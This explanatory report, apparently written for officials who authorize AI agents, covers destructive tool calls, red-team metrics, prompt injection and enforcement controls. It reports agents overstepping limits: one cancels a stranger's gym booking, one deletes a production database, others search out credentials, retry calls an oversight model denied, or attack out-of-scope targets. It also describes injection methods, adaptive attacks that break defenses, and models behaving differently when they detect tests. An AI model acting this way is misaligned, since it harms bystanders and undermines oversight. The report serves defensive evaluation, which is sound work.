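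Andrew asked the agent to undo this, and it replied that it could not, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes a message in which the agent explained that the other customer would have to join the list again. These accounts all draw on one report by Australia's ABC News. The maker of the booking software had not responded to a request for comment.

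On those facts, the call was destructive but minor. One person lost a place in a queue, and the agent could not restore it, although the gym's staff might have been able to. The Australian Signals Directorate noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. His approval would not have been enough, because a customer has no right to cancel a stranger's place. The booking system accepted the call only because it did not check who held the reservation.

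Crane was entitled to delete his own database, but he had not asked the software to do it. If it had asked him to confirm, he would presumably have said no and kept his data. In the gym incident, Andrew had asked for a better place in the queue, but he had no right to take a stranger's. Asking him to confirm would have protected the stranger only if Andrew had refused.

### Labels from the tool's author

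Developers would like software to recognize destructive calls automatically. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, includes labels for this purpose. A server offers tools, and a client, the software on the agent's side, calls them. The server's author can attach four labels to each tool. The protocol's specification (2025) defines these labels as follows.

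| Label | Meaning when true | Default if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

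The destructive and idempotent labels apply only to tools that are not read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July 2026 revision, lists no change to any of the protocol's four tool labels.

By default, a client should assume that an unlabeled tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, many servers don't label their tools, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

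An idempotent action can still be destructive, though the term is easy to mistake for "safe." An example in the documentation of Nuxt, a web development framework, marks a delete tool as destructive and also as idempotent, because deleting a record a second time changes nothing further. The idempotent label means only that a client can retry the call after a network failure.

The protocol also defines "destructive" more narrowly than an official needs. It distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, but not changes that can be undone from those that can't. A refund tool adds a payment to the ledger, so its author could honestly label it non-destructive. A tool for deleting Railway volumes would have had the same label before and after the 48-hour change. A draft Model Context Protocol post from March 2026 describes a proposed `reversibleHint`, which would distinguish moving a file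 to the trash from deleting it permanently. That would help, but an author who sets the label once for every customer cannot know which customers have working backups. The protocol's working group on annotations lists labels that change between calls as an open question.

Even a richer set of labels could not be the safeguard, because the tool's author supplies them. A malicious author can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use such a label "knowing that it's not trustable." The designers decided to call every label a hint and require clients to distrust labels from untrusted servers.

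A client can ignore those labels without becoming less safe. The defaults already assume the worst, so any label that departs from them can only lead the client to take fewer precautions. Ignoring the labels is less convenient, though, because the client has to ask for confirmation more often.

Even an honest label does not block anything. If an organization needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, the March post recommends network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. A tool's risk also depends on the other tools available in the same session. For example, an email search tool is more dangerous when the agent can also post to the web.

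In the PocketOS case, the agent composed its own request to Railway's API instead of using a tool made for deleting volumes, so Cursor had no label to check. A tool that runs arbitrary commands has one set of labels for everything it might do, so an honest author has to mark it destructive. A user who then sees a warning before every harmless command will soon stop reading the warnings.

Labels are still useful when the organization writes its own tools or has good reason to trust whoever wrote them. A client can then allow calls labeled read-only and show the user a list of files before a deletion. But the organization must base any decision to block a call on facts it has checked itself.

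### A classification for the approving official

The official should start with the credentials the agent can reach, not with its list of tools. Nobody at PocketOS had given the agent the domain token, but it could read the file that contained it. For each credential, the official works out the worst call it permits and answers the four questions about that call for the live system as it stands. Someone should already have tested a restore, because an untested backup may not work.

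The last column of the table is a starting point for the authorization. Where a call fits two rows, the stricter one applies.

| Class | How to recognize it | Example | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | Changes nothing outside the conversation and reveals nothing private | Reading the public returns policy | Allow |
| Recoverable | Staff have tested the restore and would notice the mistake in time | Deleting a volume that has a 48-hour waiting period, with someone on duty to notice | Allow, and name the person who watches for mistakes |
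| Irreversible but not destructive | Removes nothing, but nobody can take it back | Sending an email to a customer | Limit the recipients, the contents and the number of calls |
| Destructive, limited reach | The loss is costly to undo but has a ceiling the organization can bear | Paying refunds under a daily ceiling | Allow up to the ceiling, and have a person approve anything above it |
| Destructive, wide reach | The loss affects many people or hides other failures | Immediately deleting a production database; deleting the only copy of a log | Withhold the tool, or have a person approve every call |
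| Outside the requester's rights | The person behind the request could not properly order it, whatever its size | Canceling a stranger's place on a waiting list | Refuse, even if the user confirms |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested the restore, or nobody knows what the credential can do | The PocketOS domain token before April 24 | Treat as destructive with wide reach until someone finds out |

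## What a red-team finding does and does not show

An approving official who has rated each credential by the most damaging call it allows knows how much harm the agent could do to the organization, but not how likely the agent is to make that call. Red-team tests provide evidence of that likelihood. A red-team finding is a recorded, repeatable failure, along with the conditions that produced it and the effect it had. An official may see only a summary of many tests, such as a 2% attack success rate. That figure is the share of attack attempts, or of tasks attacked, in which the attacker reached the goal. The official can conclude little from it without knowing what counted as an attempt and as reaching the goal.

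### Four outcomes in one run

Suppose a red team plants an instruction in a customer's email, telling the refund agent to pay out on a different, more expensive order. A test of the agent can record four outcomes:

1. **The model states an intention.** Its reasoning or its reply announces a refund on the other order.
2. **The model requests the call.** It outputs a well-formed call to the refund tool with the other order's number.
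3. **The call executes.** The surrounding software sends the request and the payment service accepts it.
4. **The system's state changes.** The ledger shows that money has left the shop.

A model can announce an action, request it and have the request accepted, but any of these steps can happen without the next. For example, a model may announce a refund and never request it, an enforcement point may block the request, or a payment service may accept the request but the refund may later fail because the card has expired. A model can also request a refund without announcing it.

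Suppose the model replies that the email looks suspicious but still requests a $90 refund, which the shop's $50 limit blocks. A tester who reads the reply records a pass, one who counts requested calls records a failure, and one who checks the ledger records a pass. All three measurements are correct, but an official who sees only the ledger result might raise the limit to $500 without knowing that only the limit stopped the attack.

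Published tests count failures at different points in an agent's actions. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts just after Auto-review, a second model that checks some of the agent's commands, has denied a request. OpenAI counts a failure if the agent retries a similar command, even if nothing executes. GPT-5.6 Sol retried or looked for a way around the denial in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

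*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter condition for success. It analyzes a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. In 32 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent made the harmful call and its final reply hid this from the user. An agent that sent money and then told the user would have counted as resisting the attack. This condition suits measuring attacks that users don't notice, because most users read only the final reply. But the money is lost even if the agent reports it, and because such cases didn't count, the competition's success rates probably understate how often the agents made harmful calls.

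In the tool-use scenarios, a language model or a prepared file also supplied the tools' responses. A success there means only that the tested model requested the call, because there was no real ledger to change.

### Attacks and ordinary work

A successful attack is evidence that at least one input makes the agent fail, and that someone with a certain level of access and skill can find it. An unprompted failure is evidence that the agent can do harm with no attacker present. If the test tasks resemble the organization's real work, the rate of unprompted failures in testing also helps predict how often they will happen in real use.

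A model that resists prompt injection well can still act recklessly when carrying out a user's request. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of an Anthropic system card, reports that the company's Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. It also reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what its user wanted. The PocketOS deletion was a failure of this second kind, which an injection score could not have predicted.

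OpenAI publishes scores for destructive actions in simulated workplaces, with applications for email, messaging, sales and similar work. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. These are some of the failure rates for two models:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
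|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The reassuring results in the top row don't apply to the refund agent, because OpenAI would presumably class a refund to a stranger as an unauthorized transaction, even though it is destructive. The confirmation policy also needs a user present to answer. If the shop's agent works through tickets overnight, the columns without the policy may be the better guide.

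These percentages come from tasks with no attacker, but OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. A rate of 38% on such tasks doesn't mean that Sol makes an unauthorized payment in 38% of ordinary purchases.

OpenAI also ran a test closer to ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model produce that turn again. A language model simulated the tools, and a monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at the two highest severity levels and Sol received 73, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. OpenAI cautions that its internal work differs from its customers' work.

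However, Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol. In one flagged case, the user had asked about duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. PocketOS had an agent that could reach a credential nobody meant it to use, so an official with similar systems should care more about this category than about the falling total.

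Rates like these also depend on the unit being counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long task can contain hundreds. If each task takes 200 completions and no task contains more than one attempt, up to 2% of tasks could include one.

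In *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong objects to both companies' habit of drawing broad conclusions about alignment from scores on mundane tasks. The objection is fair against claims about how a model would behave in general, but it matters less to a shop, which mostly wants to know how the model handles mundane tasks.

### Old attacks and new ones

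A low attack success rate may mean that the agent is robust, or that the testers used attacks its developer already knew about. In tests published in January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much the choice of attacks affects this rate.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses AgentDojo, a public test framework with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. Each test gave the agent a legitimate task and planted an attack in data it would read while doing that task. The agent counted as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. It ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to attack on AgentDojo.

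The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had set aside. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the attackers' work. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about a company's systems.

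In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. The researchers tailored adaptive attacks to each defense, trying an input, scoring the result, and keeping and revising what worked. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

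A developer might add two of these defenses, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, to the refund agent. Spotlighting marks passages so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a separate contest, human attackers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

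Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. A defense that is expensive to break may still be good enough for a shop where an attacker could steal only $48, unless the attacker can reuse an attack developed elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. If the shop moves its agent to a cheaper and less robust model, the agent may therefore be vulnerable to attacks that others have already developed against stronger models.

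Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. In 2025, attacks collected for the Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded against most models on nearly every test behavior within 10 to 100 tries. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The company warns that fixed sets can give false security because a model that resists known attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. Newer models are also not always more robust. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, although added safeguards closed the gap.

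### One competition, three success rates

The Agent Red Teaming benchmark came from a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Three success rates describe the same event:

- About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, or some 62,000 out of 1.8 million.
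- In 12.7% of user sessions, which could contain several attempts, the participant succeeded.
- Participants succeeded against every model on 100% of the behaviors they were trying to cause.

The 100% figure is the most relevant of these for a company whose agent reads email from the public, because thousands of strangers can try as often as they like. The rate per attempt matters more where each attempt is difficult or easily noticed, as it would be for an employee attacking an internal agent that logs every message.

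The average also combined two attack routes with different success rates. Attacks that participants typed directly into the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in data the agent read. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The refund agent is mainly exposed to the second route, through instructions hidden in customers' emails.

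AI systems made the initial judgments, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had no reason to appeal successes awarded by mistake, only rejected attacks, so the count of successful attacks is probably a little high. The researchers used a stricter automated judge when they chose attacks for the benchmark.

In the successor competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, 464 participants attacked 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of submissions, because participants could see the agent's response and submit only the attacks that seemed to have worked. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates per chat ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

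Dziemian and colleagues overstate their results when they call them an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to an attacker who gets a single turn. Participants did have information that real attackers seldom have, since they saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which call they had to cause. But the rule about hiding the attack excluded some harmful runs, and successes kept rising in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants had not run out of attacks. A few skilled people also had an outsized influence on the totals, so a more skilled crowd would probably have raised the rates.

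### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, so 5% is a good success rate for an attacker who can send 20 emails for free.

Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. Under the formula, an attack that succeeds 57% of the time would be almost certain to succeed at least once in 25 attempts.

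Differences between the tasks explain at least part of the gap. Suppose that one of the five attacks never worked and the other four each worked 71% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the four would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth would still have failed, which gives 80%. CAISI's actual rates for the five tasks may have followed another pattern, but the example shows why attempts are not independent draws with the same chance of success. Twenty failures in a row suggest that the attacker has picked a resistant target and that the next attempt will probably fail too.

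Scores from 2026 show the same effect. On a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used, 3.1% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did 20.0% of attackers who had 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. For Claude Opus 5, the most robust model in that comparison, the two rates were 0.2% and 2.0%.

The benchmark's two figures do not show whether Opus 5 is about equally hard to hijack everywhere. The benchmark drew on 28 scenarios. If each counts equally, one pattern that would fit both figures is a model that is immune in 27 scenarios and, in the other, is hijacked in about 5% of single attempts and by 56% of attackers who get 15 attempts. An official whose agent does the kind of work in the weak scenario needs the result for that scenario, which is why CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. CAISI also points out that a rare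 hijack that steals a company's files can matter more than a common one that sends a harmless email.

Comparing scores from different developers is also risky. Anthropic reports a rate of 20.0% for Sol within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810, including some from April. OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra therefore shouldn't be ranked against Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5.

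### When nothing goes wrong

A test without failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a shop's refund agent handles 300 test tickets without a mistake, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% at 95% confidence, so the shop could still see about 100 failures in its next 10,000 tickets. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 clean runs.

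OpenAI's table lists Astra's rate of destructive actions as 0.0% but does not give the number of runs. If there were 200 runs, the true rate on such tasks could be as high as 1.5%. The 0.0% could also be a rounded figure that includes one failure in 5,000. Astra had no failures in another test either, and OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that the model would respect every limit in real settings.

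The rule holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as the real work. Running 30 tickets ten times each does not produce 300 independent trials. If the agent confuses customers with the same name, and none of the 30 tickets involves such a pair, repeating them won't expose the problem.

The rule also does not cover attackers, because it assumes that inputs arrive more or less at random. Suppose only one email in a million contains wording that makes the agent pay the wrong person. A test of three hundred ordinary emails will almost certainly miss it, and the shop might never meet it in ordinary use. But a fraudster who has found the wording will put it in every email he sends, and the failure rate on his emails could be close to 100%. The shop's protection against him depends on how hard the wording is to find, rather than how rare it is in honest customers'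 emails. The best evidence about that difficulty comes from skilled people who have tried to find the wording and failed.

### The test copy and the real system

Tests nearly always differ from production, and the differences can make a system look more or less secure than it would be in use. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 13 models ran with extended reasoning switched off for fairness to models without it, although many customers would leave it on. OpenAI ran several of its tests without the safeguards that protect its products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero for attackers, but only with Auto Mode switched on. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. A company that connects the same model to its own software without those protections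 can't assume the same result.

An attack that works in the test copy is usually still informative, since CAISI's attacks also worked in settings they were not written for. A test in which no attack works carries over less easily to the real system, which may contain old records, duplicate customers or a forgotten credential in a configuration file that the copy lacks. Any of these could cause a failure. OpenAI tried to measure how realistic its simulated coding tasks were by showing a model pairs of real and simulated records and asking it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

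Testers are trying to narrow the gap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held further rounds of its competition through August 2026 and has since opened a three-week bug bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that runs the agent loop in finished products.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Some models produce reasoning that mentions a possible test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It matters because a model that behaves well when its input looks like a test may behave worse when the input looks real.

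In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so visible awareness doesn't explain all of the improvement. This check can't detect a model that changes its behavior during an evaluation without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

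Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehavior under these conditions are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In a comment to NIST, listed in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, it recommended work on ways to deal with evaluation awareness in agents.

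Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems.

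But the Institute doesn't yet know whether that is so. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that treats a test as fake might also treat a production system as fake, for instance because the customer names look invented. The official should therefore count such a run as a failure and record that the model treated the test as fake.

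Testers can reduce the problem of evaluation awareness by building the test from real records and comparing the agent's reasoning in tests with its reasoning in production. Evaluation awareness does not affect the part of a test that checks an enforcement point. For example, the shop's $50 limit blocks a $90 refund regardless of the model's reasoning.

### What a usable finding contains

An official can base an authorization on a finding only if it describes the failure, the conditions under which it occurred and the strength of the evidence. The example below is an invented finding about the refund agent.

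| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Model version, standing instructions, tools, credentials and active safeguards | Refund agent, October version; payment key valid for any card; $50 limit on |
| **Source** | Attack or ordinary work; for an attack, who could carry it out and what they must know | Attack by anyone who can email the shop and knows another order's number |
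| **Outcomes** | How many runs reached each of the four outcomes | Stated intention in 4 runs, requested call in 6, executed call in 2, changed ledger in 2 |
| **Effect** | The loss, its likely ceiling and whether anyone can undo it | $79 sent to strangers; no daily ceiling; recovery unlikely |
| **Count** | Failures, trials and what counts as a trial | 6 harmful requests in 40 emails, each email counted once |
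| **Effort** | Who tested, for how long, and whether they revised their attacks | Two testers, three days, revised after each result |
| **Repeatability** | What happened when the team ran the same input again | The best attack led to a harmful request in 9 of 20 repeats |
| **Differences from production** | Anything in the test that the live system lacks, or the reverse | Play money; 500 orders instead of 80,000; no duplicate names |
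| **Evaluation awareness** | How often the reasoning mentioned a test | 5 of 40 runs |
| **Coverage** | What the team did not try | Attached images; several customers acting together |
| **Evidence** | Date, call log and the records before and after | Tests of October 1–3; log and both ledgers on file |

The attack's exact wording should be kept in a separate file with restricted access. The team needs it to repeat the test after a fix, but anyone else who obtains it could use it in an attack. Dziemian and colleagues similarly restricted access to their data. They published their test software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, none of which had worked on any closed model. They gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and shared the full set only with the British and American government institutes.

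## Controls that decide whether a single call may run

In the invented finding about the refund agent, the shop's $50 limit blocked four of the six harmful refunds that the model requested. The limit is an enforcement point because ordinary code compares the amount in the tool call with a fixed number, and a customer's email can't change the code or the number.

A developer can put several kinds of control between the model and the payment service. Each stops some harmful calls, misses others, and blocks or delays some legitimate work.

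### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an enforcement point

The shop could instead write "never refund more than $50" in the agent's standing instructions, and the model would usually comply. But the model receives that instruction as text alongside the customer's email, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that agents cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from malicious ones in untrusted data. If the model requested a $90 refund anyway, the instruction would not stop the payment.

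*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested two prompt-based defenses. On AgentDojo, attacks against an agent running on Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defense, 9.6% when the software repeated the user's request to the model, and 11.2% with spotlighting. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads the attack over several records in a long task, the rates were 76.3%, 72.1% and 74.4%. Instructions are still worth writing, because they can reduce the number of harmful calls that other controls have to catch.

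### Leaving a tool out

An agent cannot call a tool that its software doesn't offer. If the shop's agent only summarizes complaints, the developer can leave out the refund tool, so no planted email can trigger a refund through it.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose software that hides each risky tool until the current task needs it and a trusted step has authorized it. They tested the method on simulated office tasks with a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could. With all the tools visible, the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted every time. The rate fell to 25% when the software showed only the tools needed for the next step, and to zero when it also required authorization. Tests with seven language models produced the same 25% and zero rates.

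The zero follows from the design, because the targeted tool was unavailable during the attack. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not stop an agent from passing bad arguments to an authorized tool. In one of their tasks, reading a colleague's email counts as confirming the recipient and makes the email-sending tool available, but the method doesn't then check whom the agent emails. It also fails if an attacker can forge the authorization.

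Hiding tools can also prevent legitimate work. With one poorly chosen setting, half of the tasks that needed an authorized tool failed because the tool stayed hidden from the agent. With a better setting, the agent completed every task, but the researchers knew the steps of these tasks in advance.

A developer might offer both narrow and broad tools and trust the model to pick the narrow one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three tools with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The simulation sometimes made the narrower tools fail with a temporary fault, such as a connection error. The researchers counted a failure if the agent used a broader tool while an adequate narrower one remained untried.

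Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Temporary faults made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrower tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

The definition is strict, because a person who had just hit two connection errors might also try something different. But the PocketOS agent also turned to a more powerful token after a credential error.

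Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of needlessly powerful tools. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.8% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, up from 21.6%, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to prefer narrow tools reduced their use, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at tool choice worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. That is still high enough that a developer should remove any broad tool the job doesn't need.

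### Narrow credentials, checks, limits and delays

A short tool list does not restrict an agent that can run its own commands and find credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

When a credential is narrow, the service that receives the call enforces the restriction. If the shop's payment key can only refund the card that paid, the payment service will refuse any other card, however the agent obtained the key. If the key also expires, perhaps after an hour, a copy forgotten in a file soon becomes useless. Neither limit prevents a mistaken refund to the right card while the key is valid. The drawback is that a task stops when its key expires or lacks a permission, and an impatient employee may then issue a broader key.

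A policy check is code that examines every call and its arguments before the call runs. For a refund, it can confirm that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already, and that the amount doesn't exceed the price. This catches an excessive amount or a repeated refund, but not a customer who falsely claims their kettle is cracked, because all the arguments in that call are valid. The check will also reject some honest requests, such as one from a customer whose original card has been canceled.

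Amount and rate limits cap the loss when every call looks valid. Under a daily ceiling of $500, the fraud ring would get ten refunds, or $480, instead of $9,600. Honest customers who complained later that day would have to wait, so the shop should set the ceiling well above its normal volume.

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. The shop could hold refunds in a queue overnight, much as Railway now does with deleted volumes, though customers would get their money a day later. The delay helps only if someone is watching and the agent's credential cannot skip the queue or empty the trash. It cannot stop a leak unless the outgoing message also waits in the queue.

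### Where an argument came from

Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from the shop's packaging supplier, and a fraudster has altered the invoice to show his own bank account. The agent uses the right tool and the right amount but the wrong payee. Limits and delays reduce the damage, but software can prevent the payment if it keeps track of where each argument came from:

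1. Before the agent opens the invoice, the software turns the employee's request into a permission for one payment. The payee must come from the shop's own supplier record. The amount may come from the invoice, up to a ceiling.
2. The agent opens the invoice, and the software labels everything in it as untrusted.
3. The model outputs a payment call with the account number from the invoice.
4. The enforcement point checks each argument against the permission. The amount passes. The payee fails because it came from the invoice, and the software blocks the call.
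5. If the agent tries again with the account in the supplier record, the call runs and uses up the permission, so a second payment would fail.

The same document can be trusted for one purpose and not for another. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that a web page may be safe to summarize but unsafe if it determines who receives an email.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the starting point for much of this work. CaMeL divides the job between two models. One plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. The other reads untrusted data and returns values but cannot call tools. An instruction in an invoice therefore cannot add a step to the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) traces this two-model arrangement to Simon Willison. CaMeL runs the plan in its own interpreter, which tags each value with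 its source and permitted readers.

ToolFence keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks calls from outside it. A separate model, which sees only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, writes the permissions. Each sensitive argument must match a value in the request or in a trusted record, or come from a named field in the output of a named tool. Ordinary code then compares every call with these permissions. If the agent needs an unforeseen step, another isolated model decides whether to add a permission for it.

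*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a system that separates what prompted an action from what authorizes it. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to take the file's identifier from a search result. The same result might also contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. SARA lets the agent use the identifier because it helps carry out the user's request. It records the stranger's address as proposed by outside text, and the address cannot become legitimate later just because it reappears in the agent's history.

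The table shows results for CaMeL and both newer systems. The percentages for completed tasks come from runs with no attack.

| Defense | Benchmark and model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 43.1% |
| SARA | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.06% | 72.5% → 66.7% |
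| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.11% | 72.5% → 40.9% |
| SARA | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% → 0.17% | 65.0% → 56.0% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% → 0.12% | 65.0% → 25.3% |

AgentDyn's tasks depend more on information that the agent discovers along the way, which is probably why both defenses reduced task completion more there. CaMeL's figures come from teams promoting rival systems, and they vary with the model. On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced task completion by 16 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about half the reduction with GPT-4o-mini. In Li and colleagues' test, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long.

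Much of ToolFence's protection comes from checking a call's arguments. When Li and colleagues removed that check and left the rest in place, attack success on another benchmark rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. They also tested 285 unauthorized calls, adding one restriction at a time. A check on the tool alone let through 89% of the calls. Adding a check on sources reduced this to 81%, a check on the stage of the task to 41%, and a limit on the number of uses to under 2%. None of the 227 legitimate calls failed. The researchers wrote many of the unauthorized calls to be repeats or to come at the wrong stage, which partly explains why the last two restrictions had such a large effect.

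The near-zero rates in the table don't guarantee safety, because they come from ready-made attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers do much better when they tailor attacks to a defense. An attacker cannot use persuasive text to get a wrong account number past a check in ordinary code, but might fool the models that write or extend the permissions. On AgentLAB's long tasks, attacks succeeded against ToolFence 29.4% of the time. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a malicious step looks necessary, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission.

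A system that tracks sources also has to follow information through a language model, which may summarize or translate it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the agent runs a tool only if an email contains the word "urgent." The email determines whether the call happens, but no value from the email appears in the call's arguments. CaMeL's planning model avoids much of this problem by not reading the email, but then has less information to complete the task with.

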